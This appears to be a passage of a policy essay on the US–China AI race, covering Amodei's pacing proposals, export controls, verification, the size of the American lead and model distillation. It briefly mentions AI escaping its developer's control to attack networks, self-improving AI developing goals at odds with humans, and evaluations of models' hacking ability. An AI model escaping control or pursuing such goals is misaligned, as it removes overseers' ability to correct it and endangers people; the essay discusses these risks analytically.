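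But Amodei would let American companies slow down only by the length of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. He writes that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to the world, in a passage quoted in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026). He argues that those projects would take the risks that American companies were trying to avoid, and that even if nothing went wrong, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028*, published by his company, Anthropic, also argues that the Chinese Communist Party is the regime most able to use frontier AI to entrench authoritarian rule.

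Amodei therefore supports export controls and wants to prevent the theft and unauthorized distillation of American models (training another model on their outputs). In his plan, these measures create more time for safety, because American companies can wait longer if China is further behind.

The second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), followed on 30 November and outlined a law for frontier developers. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes its five principles in detail:

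1. Companies would assess the risks of a new frontier model when they started training it and when they started using it internally, as well as before release. They would have to report serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Regulators could block the release, training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.
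3. Outside evaluators would have access to every frontier company similar to an employee's.
4. For an initial 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a much more capable model to develop the next frontier models, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
5. Regulators would stop companies from training or deploying models above certain levels of ability unless safety had improved to match. An agency would set the levels, and Amodei does not suggest any.

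The wait of 60 to 90 days is narrower than a pause in AI development. It is meant to keep people involved when one model helps build the next, and it would not by itself prevent a company from selling the new model or continuing research with older ones. Amodei still calls a general pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. Anthropic has meanwhile postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

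### The replies

Altman agreed in September that the industry needed to pace frontier AI development, and promised to let outside evaluators into OpenAI. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also supported the call, according to *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. But Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that supporting pacing did not commit any of them to the whole plan. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, called the fears overblown.

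Other critics thought Amodei was asking for too little. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

The day after the first essay, Trump responded that the United States was leading China and that whoever won the AI race "wins", as Chen (2026) recounts in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*. He then called the threat to humanity a "hoax" and wrote that the only safeguard AI needed was a "high IQ" president. Later that month he told reporters that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". He said the United States was ahead by a year or more and that whoever is ahead should not "open it up" to a rival, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety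 channel*.

The last remark is a reason to refuse inspections as well as limits. But if the lead really is a year, Amodei's proposal is easier to accept, because a wait of 60 to 90 days would use up only part of that lead. The administration has not rejected all of his ideas. Amodei notes that a White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

Axios reported in December that Sacks had called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was shaping regulation to suit itself. Anthropic would benefit if export controls held back its Chinese competitors. But Amodei's law would exempt smaller companies, which regulatory capture usually harms, and would mainly burden Anthropic and its largest American rivals. Even if Sacks is right, the wait might still make AI safer.

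### Mistrust and shared danger

The best case against an agreement with China is that nobody could be sure China was keeping it. Satellites can't reveal what a data center is doing, so inspectors would need to find out what its chips were running, and both countries would worry about exposing commercial and military secrets. China could sign an agreement, hide a project and take the lead while the United States kept its word. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons similarly had no system of inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it and secretly expanded its program.

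Supporters of an agreement can reply that large AI projects are hard to hide completely, because training the strongest models takes huge numbers of chips and a lot of electricity. Amodei wants embedded evaluators partly so that outsiders can verify promises about pace. He has no similar solution for China, which would have to admit foreign inspectors or accept some other check.

Good inspections can make an agreement worthwhile even if they are imperfect and the other government is quite likely to cheat. In the inequality introduced earlier, *p* was the amount by which a rule raises the chance of losing the lead. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 50% chance that China would try to cheat and a 20% chance that inspectors would miss it. The chance of undetected cheating is then 10%, whereas without inspections it could be close to 50%. With inspections, *p* is lower still if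 some secret projects would fail and the United States could speed up again once it caught the others.

The case for an agreement is that some dangers don't depend on which country wins the race. A model that escapes its developer's control and attacks computer networks may harm people in both countries. Bauschard accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei overlooks this point when he turns to China. Amodei warns that AI may escape human control, but then assumes the same systems would obey whichever government owned them.

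That criticism is only partly fair, because Amodei's first complaint about Chinese projects is that they would run the same risks of losing control. But that concern gives him a strong reason to want Chinese developers to be safer as well as slower, and export controls can't make them safer.

A race could also lead to war. Bauschard cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, warned that Beijing might move against Taiwan or attack the American AI effort if it thought American companies were close to AGI. This is speculative, but it means a large American lead could be dangerous too.

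A more immediate difficulty with Amodei's plan is that China would have to accept limits while it was behind and the United States was denying it chips. The United States made a comparable offer in 1946, when it alone had the atomic bomb. It proposed putting atomic energy under international control and giving up its own bombs once inspections were working. The Soviet Union refused to forgo the bomb on those terms and tested one three years later.

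Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent instead thinks Beijing wants to discuss AI safety only because the United States is ahead, according to *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026). Both views could be right, since a country that is behind might gladly discuss accidents but reject any agreement that kept it behind.

The United States reached arms agreements with the Soviet Union, which it trusted no more than it now trusts China. Yet American officials sometimes describe the rivalry with China in a way that makes any agreement seem pointless. In June 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called America "the superhero" and China the "supervillain", according to an article posted by the Office of Senator Jim Banks. This is American exceptionalism in its ideological sense, and it makes American restraint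 look like helping the villain.

### China's stated position

President Xi Jinping said at the White House in September that the United States and China had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control", according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). His government objected to Amodei's first essay. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper good international governance. Xin Qiang, a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, told the state-run Global Times that governance should not become a way to lock in existing technological advantages.

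There are good reasons not to take China's position at face value. Almost anyone can endorse the goal of keeping AI under human control, and the phrase doesn't specify which humans. Beijing did not support the binding measures that European leaders proposed. China would also benefit from the openness it recommends, since the country that is behind in AI gains most when others share their technology and lift export controls.

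The Chinese Communist Party guards its power closely, so it has its own reasons to fear AI systems that nobody can control. Other governments could learn more about China's intentions by proposing a specific limit with inspections than by studying its leaders' speeches.

### What the two governments agreed

American and Chinese officials have discussed AI despite the rivalry. During a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Bessent said the two sides would set up a protocol to keep criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models.

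The clearest written commitments came from Xi's visit to Washington in September. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, which announced a communication channel for incidents and a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, due to meet again by November. Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes it sound fake, and the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the new term. *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, confirmed both the dialogue and the channel but called the technology AI.

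The Arabic news site Arab48 (2026) noted that the fact sheet did not say how the channel would work, which agencies would run it or what would count as an incident. If a Chinese company's model broke into American computers, for example, officials would need to know whether Beijing had to report it and how quickly.

The two leaders discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China's account repeated Xi's phrase about human control. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

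The leaders did put other promises in writing that week. They issued a declaration with Russia that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit* (2026). An unwritten promise about military AI is less reliable because either government can later deny making it or describe it differently.

Back in Washington on 20 November, Trump said that the two countries could work together on safeguards and that "whoever wins SI wins". He could hold both views because nothing announced so far requires either country to slow down or admit inspectors. The talks show that the rivals can cooperate on accidents, but not whether China would accept a limit on its own AI development, since neither government has publicly offered one.

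## Whether China and the United States are running the same race

The China argument assumes that China and the United States are competing for the same prize. A race in the strict sense needs at least two parties trying to win, a shared finish line, and a prize that goes mostly to whoever gets there first. Two inventors working on the same device are in a race because only one of them can get the patent.

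Countries can be serious rivals without meeting these conditions. The difference matters for regulation. An inventor delayed by a few months could lose the whole patent, but a carmaker that launches a new model a few months late usually loses only some sales.

### Arms races, markets and diffusion

An arms race has no finish line, because each country arms in response to the other and either can change the balance later. The United States was far ahead in long-range missiles in 1961, but the Soviet Union had caught up by the end of the decade. A contest for market share has no finish line either, and customers can divide their money among several companies. Airbus started long after Boeing but was delivering more airliners by 2003.

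Countries can also compete in diffusion, the spread of a technology's use through an economy. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that diffusion largely decides which countries become great powers. He reasons that general-purpose technologies such as electricity and computers keep improving for decades, have uses in almost every industry, and raise productivity only after businesses reorganize around them, so the country that gains most is the one that uses them most widely, even if another country invented them. For these technologies, Ding rejects the usual view that a country rises by dominating an important new industry and taking most of its profits before rivals catch up.

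In the late nineteenth century, for example, Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding credits the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts across many American industries, and the schools that trained large numbers of mechanical engineers. Japan dominated memory chips and consumer electronics in the 1980s but never overtook the United States, where businesses adopted computers more widely.

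If AI is like electricity, reaching AGI a few months early matters less than how many factories and hospitals use AI well ten years later, and one country's success at that doesn't prevent the other's. But Ding relies on a few historical cases, and none of the technologies in them could do research. People who expect AGI to bring lasting dominance think AI will be able to, so the history can't settle the question.

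### What winning means in Washington

American officials and their advisers have named several finish lines. For Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, the finish line is AGI and the superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) that would soon follow. In his 2024 essay *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of the series *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that superintelligence would bring "a decisive economic and military advantage". Later that year the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, as *Against racing to AGI* (2025) recounts.

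If Aschenbrenner is right, this is a race in the strict sense, and the United States should deny China chips and guard its own models closely. But his view is a poor argument for light-touch regulation. The original Manhattan Project was a secret government monopoly run by the Army. Aschenbrenner also wanted a large lead partly so that the United States could use some of it to make AI safe, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*.

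For Sacks, the United States wins the race if the world runs on American chips and models. Transformer reports that he would rather have Chinese AI systems run on American chips than give China a reason to develop its own. This makes the race a contest for market share, which is a reason to sell chips as widely as possible, even to China.

For Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, the goal is military advantage. He has said that military AI will be a race in which "speed wins", and that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not reliably do what people intend. *The AI Race Isn't Real*, a Lawfare article by the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), quotes these remarks. Hegseth's goal implies an arms race, which favors rapid adoption of AI by the American armed forces and keeping useful chips away from China's.

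The White House combined all these goals in its AI Action Plan. It predicted that the country with the largest "AI ecosystem" would set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits, and it compared the contest to the space race.

Whether a law could make the United States lose depends on which of these goals matters. Requiring a license to train frontier models might delay AGI, but a rule about software that screens job applicants would not. That rule could matter in a contest over diffusion, because it might discourage employers from using AI or make people trust AI more. Neither rule would do much to stop the Pentagon from buying drones. Someone who cites "the race" against both rules is making two arguments, and one may be much weaker than the other.

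Combining the contests also makes it hard to say when the United States is far enough ahead. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that several people in Washington said tighter controls on China would make them more comfortable with slowing AI down. None of them could say how large a lead would be enough. Chinese models have stayed months behind on general benchmarks, but with so many comparisons available, China will always be ahead in something. People also worry about those other strengths, many of which Qian argues are not critical to frontier AI.

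### Export controls and the changing goal

American policy on export controls has depended on which goal officials had in mind. On 7 October 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The bureau justified the restrictions by describing advanced chips as "critical for military advantage". A year later, it added less powerful chips and extended its licensing requirements to 43 countries to stop China from buying through middlemen, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023).

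The technology analyst Paul Triolo thinks the military explanation is incomplete. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, he traces the controls partly to the belief that whoever reached AGI first would gain a decisive strategic advantage. He points out that the companies building China's best models are civilian, with few or no links to the armed forces. This suggests that officials wanted to slow Chinese AI in general, though it doesn't make the military concern unreasonable, since an army could later use a civilian model.

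The Biden administration went furthest in January 2025 with its AI Diffusion Rule, which required licenses for advanced chips worldwide and controlled the weights of the most advanced models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule (Mondaq, *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, 2025). The Trump administration had also banned sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China to satisfy the earlier limits, but it reversed that ban in July.

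In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers, in line with Sacks's policy of keeping China on American chips. Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon now lists as Chinese military companies. None of the approved chips had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China.

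Then the administration moved back toward denying China computing power. Since 2023, US rules had barred sending advanced chips to a third country "for an entity" headquartered in China. But the rules did not expressly cover renting, so data centers in Malaysia and neighboring countries bought the chips and sold time on them to Chinese companies. BIS had advised that providing computing capacity as a service fell outside its rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). On 16 November 2026, BIS released a rule against such rentals, and it now maintains that they had been illegal since 2023. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) suggests that the ban is new.

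Under the new rule, a supplier needs a license to send chips to any data center that will give Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is roughly the maximum output of 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule also covers foreign data centers that use the chips to train models for Chinese companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Six months earlier, the Commerce Department was willing to let Tencent own 200 times as many chips.

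BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it, which WilmerHale reads as a sign of disagreement inside the government. Congress may settle part of the dispute. House leaders of both parties support adding chip restrictions to the annual defense bill, and one proposal would permanently ban both sales of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them.

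*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, published a month before the new rule, treats the H200 decision as evidence that the United States has not raced consistently. The rule weakens that evidence but doesn't remove it, because a government that was sure AGI would decide the future would be very unlikely to have approved the sales.

### What China's government wants

China's 2017 plan for AI, which started much of the American alarm, set out to beat other countries. It aimed for Chinese AI to reach a world-leading level by 2030 and for China to become the world's main center of AI innovation, though the Chinese wording can also mean "a major center". But the plan was mostly about research, industry and public services, and more than one country can be a leading center of innovation.

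The AI+ Initiative of 2025, China's most detailed AI strategy, focuses on diffusion. Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology fellow at the Asia Society, says it aims to get AI into 70% of industry and later 90%, and he contrasts this with the American focus on AGI (*The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Council on Foreign Relations). Transformer notes that the initiative does not mention AGI or superintelligence, and that China's main planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. Beijing seems to see AI much as Ding does. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, adds that Chinese officials want widespread use that they can monitor and steer.

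China's 15th Five-Year Plan, from March 2026, mentions "general artificial intelligence" but commits only to "explore development paths" for it. The usual Chinese term for AGI is also less dramatic than the English one. Transformer translates it more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which could mean just AI with uses in many industries. An American who reads the plan as announcing a race to AGI may therefore be reading into it an idea that Chinese planners did not intend.

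Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, wrote in The Wire China that most of Beijing's influential advisers doubted that AGI was imminent or that current methods were enough to reach it. They found no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. The government would need to bring scattered chips together for such a project, and Transformer found no concerted effort to do that. In 2025 Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20 chips, mainly to help Chinese chipmakers. If Beijing had thought that AGI was near and that being first mattered above all else, it would probably have wanted every chip it could get.

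The government's newest guidelines, which the Communist Party and the cabinet issued on 9 October 2026, are more ambitious about the technology itself. They call for breakthroughs in AI theory and more computing power, and promise to use the "new nationwide system", in which the state directs resources toward important technologies. But they also warn officials against "blind investment" and threaten to hold them responsible for major losses, according to The Business Times' *China vows to curb tech bubbles, keep AI risks in check* (2026). A government that saw itself in a race for permanent dominance would be unlikely to warn against spending too much. VOA's *US and China take different paths on super intelligence regulation* notes that the guidelines only set a direction, so their effect will depend on how the ministries carry them out.

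### Money and Chinese companies

Graylin, a critic of the race framing, gave a rough estimate on a podcast that the United States spends more than $1 trillion a year on AI and China between $50 billion and $80 billion. By that estimate, America spends at least twelve times as much, and Abiri's figures for private investment in 2024 give almost the same ratio. Transformer reports that Zhipu, one of China's leading AI developers, had raised about $2 billion, including its public share sale, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

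However, spending is weak evidence of what China wants. Chinese companies have less money to invest and can't freely buy the best chips, so they might spend far less than American ones even if they wanted AGI just as much. Some Chinese commitments are also large. Alibaba announced in February 2025 that it would spend $53 billion on cloud computing and AI over three years. The state-controlled Bank of China promised 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) for AI and related industries over five years.

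The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, went further in September 2025 and named superintelligence as the ultimate goal. Graylin thinks only one or two Chinese developers share the American outlook on AGI. He may be right about how much they would commit to it, but China would need only one company to succeed.

Some Chinese researchers also imagine a different route to AGI. Zhu Songchun, who runs a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, doubts that making language models bigger will be enough. Like Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, he thinks true AGI must be able to act in the physical world. If they are right, China's investment in robots is part of its pursuit of AGI. The robots could be very useful in factories either way.

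### The argument that the race is a fiction

Ó hÉigeartaigh argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the story of a race for global dominance between the United States and China began as a fiction and largely remains one. "A race needs at least two competitors trying to win", he writes, in a passage that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes at length. He thinks the real race to AGI is between mostly American companies, which use China to justify it. He does not deny the wider rivalry, and he and Loke call competition between the two countries inevitable for now.

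He also worries about what would happen if some officials believed that superintelligence would decide the future while others considered it a fantasy. He asks whether nuclear deterrence would have worked if decision-makers had held very different ideas of what nuclear weapons could do. A government that saw AI as ordinary industrial technology might not understand why its rival was ready to take enormous risks over a data center.

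Arbel and Tokson argue that even if both countries are trying to win, there is no finish line, and being first brings little lasting reward because knowledge about AI leaks too quickly. Google published the design behind modern language models in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but competitors could see from the release that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had its own version four months later. Rivals can also copy a model through distillation, which means training their own model on its outputs. Anthropic says that three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

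They conclude that moving faster can help a competitor catch up. They add that customers switch easily between models, and that AI has few of the network effects that make a service like Facebook more valuable as more people join. The only way to win permanently would be to use a temporary advantage to conquer or disable China, and they think anyone who wants that should say so.

Arbel and Tokson are right that much of the reward for being first in AI has been temporary, but they also mention exceptions. A few countries have kept their leads in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines for decades, because these depend on factories and on skills that are hard to write down. AI depends partly on those chipmaking machines. Arbel and Tokson accept that the United States could seek a lasting lead by investing in chip design, chipmaking machines, data centers and electricity generation,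 but they want it to keep weighing the costs and benefits of regulating AI, as it does for drugs or cars.

Their argument is weakest on AI that improves itself. They expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to slow such a process, and think competitors would catch up soon after starting their own. But when progress is faster, a lead of the same number of months means a larger gap in capability. Suppose China is six months behind. If AI's capabilities, on some measure, double every year, the best American models are about 1.4 times as capable as the best Chinese ones. If they double every month, the American models are 64 times as capable. Nobody knows whether progress could stay that fast for long, but four months after the Lawfare article, Amodei warned that AI was already speeding up its own development.

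Even a large advantage might not last. A writer for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, expects Chinese companies to follow closely if American ones achieve superintelligence, and points out that the United States could not keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb. That monopoly lasted four years. Whether a temporary advantage would be decisive depends on what the leading country was willing and able to do with it before its rival caught up.

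### Why China may still be racing

The best reply to Ó hÉigeartaigh is that companies can be in a race even if their government hasn't announced or intended one. The United States never set up the Manhattan Project-style program that the commission recommended, so by the same test the US government isn't racing to AGI either. If the ambitions of OpenAI and Anthropic are enough to make a race, those of DeepSeek and Alibaba should count too. The Communist Party could also take control of AGI if a Chinese company built it, so the Chinese government's present lack of interest is less reassuring than it sounds.

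China is also competing for Sacks's prize, whatever it says about AGI. In July 2026 Xi Jinping said that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country", and he has since proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS countries, a group of large developing economies. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) describes this as a way to give developing countries an alternative to Western AI. A country that builds its services on free Chinese models is less likely to buy American ones, even though Xi presents the proposal as cooperation. The two governments want the same customers, though both can win some of them.

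A race to AGI could also be secret, so a rival's official silence is poor evidence that it isn't racing. During the 1960s the Soviet Union did not admit that it was trying to land people on the moon, and after Apollo 11 it let foreigners believe that it had never tried. But its government had approved a landing program in August 1964, and its moon rocket failed in all four launches between 1969 and 1972. Moscow did not publicly acknowledge the program until 1989.

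But the moon race also supports the critics. The Soviets decided to attempt a moon landing more than three years after Kennedy announced the American goal, and partly in response to it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* similarly warns that China may feel compelled to race if Americans keep insisting that it already is. The Soviet program was also not completely secret, because American spy satellites photographed the launch site. A large Chinese AGI project would probably leave some signs too.

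China's plans can also change, and much of the evidence that it is not racing dates from 2025 or early 2026. On 16 November 2026, an article in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, discussed an "intelligence explosion", in which AI would rapidly improve itself. It warned that such AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese publication. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), the article did not call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view.

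Chinese developers have become more open about the idea of AI that improves itself. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improving AI "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence, although Alibaba's stated goal is superintelligence.

This is the best evidence that part of the Chinese AI industry is pursuing the goal that Aschenbrenner described, but it is much weaker evidence about the government. The *Qiushi* article shows that an idea central to the American case for racing has reached the Party's own journal, though as a danger. Officials who believe in an intelligence explosion could try to reach one first, or they could decide that nobody should. The clearest sign that Beijing had chosen to race would be an order to pool the country's best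 chips for a few developers.

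## How large the American lead is and what it is worth

By most measures, the best Chinese models are four to eight months behind the best American ones. In June 2026 Sacks put the lead at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes his conclusion that "every month counts". How much a month counts depends on how rivals catch up, whether an American rule would delay China too, and what the leading country could do with the time.

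### Measuring the gap

Epoch AI, a research institute, compares the best American and Chinese models using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. It also compares closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download. The gap between closed and open-weight models is a rough guide to the gap between American and Chinese ones, because most of the strongest open-weight models are now Chinese.

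The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in mathematics, science, programming, hacking and abstract reasoning. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has measured how well open-weight models can hack. Heffernan (2026) explains in *United States vs China* that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index uses Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers.

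| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best American and Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Best closed and open-weight models in early 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | Leading American models and DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| UK AISI | Closed and open-weight models at hacking, June 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
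| Stanford AI Index | People's preferences between answers, March 2026 | 2.7% |

The Stanford percentage means very little, even though it makes the two countries look almost equal. Arena scores work like chess ratings, where only the difference in points matters. The best American model had 1,503 points and the best Chinese one 1,464, and adding 1,000 points to both would shrink the percentage without changing how often people prefer one model to the other. On a standard rating scale, a 39-point difference means people prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time, which is a small advantage, though many of the questions people ask are too easy to separate the best models.

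The gap between American and Chinese models is wider on harder tests. On a public set of difficult science questions, CAISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 90%. The scores were 79% and 46% on a mostly secret set of abstract puzzles, and 78% and 44% on a secret programming test. Secret tests are better evidence because developers can't train their models on the questions. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro appeared to be about two months behind rather than eight. CAISI is part of a government that wants to be ahead, but it chose its tests in advance and reproduced one of DeepSeek's results to check that it was running the model properly.

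The gap also depends on the task. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, it beat the leading American models at designing web pages and apps, which Axios covered in *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later the British and American institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company's network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. In another test, which used 41 flaws in the software that runs Chrome's web pages, K3 never took full control, while the best American models did so for 20 of the flaws on average.

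K3 still completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, so it could do harm despite being behind. At a Council on Foreign Relations event, Chris McGuire said K3 was about six months behind in hacking. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap for open-weight models in general at six to seven months.

The same scores can give different estimates of the lead in months. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index had been rising by 14 points a year, so the 8-point gap between closed and open-weight models in early 2026 equalled about seven months of progress. Yet it measured a delay of only four months. Both figures can be correct because progress comes in jumps. When an American company releases a much better model, the gap in points grows at once, but the date on which an American model first matched today's Chinese ones does not change. In *Have Chinese AI Models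 Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 recommends fitting a smooth line to each country's scores to reduce this problem.

The direction of change is uncertain too. UK AISI found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind in hacking in 2025, so they had gained ground by mid-2026. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reports that Bloomberg's analysts put Chinese models 6% behind overall in June 2026, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. But by late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could widen to nine months as the United States restricted chips and distillation. Epoch AI's average since 2023 is still the best single estimate because it doesn't depend on one release or one kind of task.

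All these comparisons leave out models that companies have built but not released. In June 2026 the Trump administration was still debating how Anthropic should release Fable 5 and Mythos 5. If an American company releases a model four months after building it and a Chinese company releases its own after one month, the American lead in development is three months longer than the lead in public models. Chinese companies may also have unreleased models, but they have usually had more reason to release quickly because they need to attract users. Unreleased models matter most in a race to AGI and hardly at all in a contest for customers, who can't buy them.

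### Chips and money

The American advantage in computing power is much larger than the advantage in models. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that reduce AI risk, puts the computing advantage at roughly 16 to 1. The main reason is chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that the Chinese company Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. That figure could fall to about 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't buy foreign memory chips.

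American private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in 2025, according to Stanford index figures reported by Caixin Global (2026). Heffernan puts the Chinese figure at $12.4 billion, though this leaves out much of the money the Chinese government directs to the industry. He also cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that the largest American cloud companies would spend $764 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026, against $102 billion for their Chinese counterparts.

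China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, and some Americans think this will let China win the AI race. Qian replies that factories use most of that power and that electricity can't replace missing chips. The extra electricity could matter more later, if China learns to make good chips in large numbers. Over the next year or two, a shortage of chips will probably limit China more than electricity will, and that period matters most for a rule that causes a delay of months.

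If the United States has 16 times China's computing power, its lead ought to be longer than six or seven months.

### How followers catch up

Abiri describes several ways AI knowledge spreads. Costs fall quickly, so a follower can repeat last year's achievement for much less. The price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens (a token is roughly a word or part of one) in under two years. Companies publish many models and methods, and researchers take what they know to new employers. Chinese companies have also had to use scarce chips efficiently, and some have become very good at it.

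The most disputed method is distillation. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank that works on national security, describes the basic technique, which usually goes like this:

1. A developer chooses a skill, such as repairing software, and writes a large number of prompts that require it.
2. It sends the prompts to a stronger model and saves the responses.
3. It throws out the bad ones, for example by running the code to see whether it works.
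4. It trains its own model to give responses like those it kept.

Training a model on a stronger model's answers saves money because the stronger model's developer has already paid for the research behind those answers. The follower still needs a capable model of its own and enough chips to train it. That model also learns mainly the skills covered by the follower's questions, which may help explain why some models do better on familiar benchmarks than on new ones.

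Distillation is common and often legitimate. Companies use it to make smaller versions of their own models, and OpenAI sells tools for it. But OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to distill their models into competing ones. On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web. Reuters reported in November that during talks in July Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. It is, but the American complaint is that the companies did it without permission. China's embassy called the accusations against Moonshot entirely unfounded.

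It is uncertain how much distillation helps Chinese developers. Heffernan reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the American advantage in computing power would produce a lead of about 13 months without distillation, and that distillation cuts this lead by about half. America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* adds that Chinese models have stayed a steady few months behind, as one would expect if each American release set off a new round of copying. But falling costs and published research could also produce a steady delay. An author in War on the Rocks thinks it would be difficult to isolate the effect of distillation. One American official told Reuters that it was the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people who knew Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

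If the estimate of 13 months is roughly right, it weakens the case against safety rules. Preventing unauthorized distillation could add about six months to the American lead, which is more time than many proposed rules would take away. A government that wanted to protect the lead could start by preventing such distillation.

### Whether a short lead is worth having

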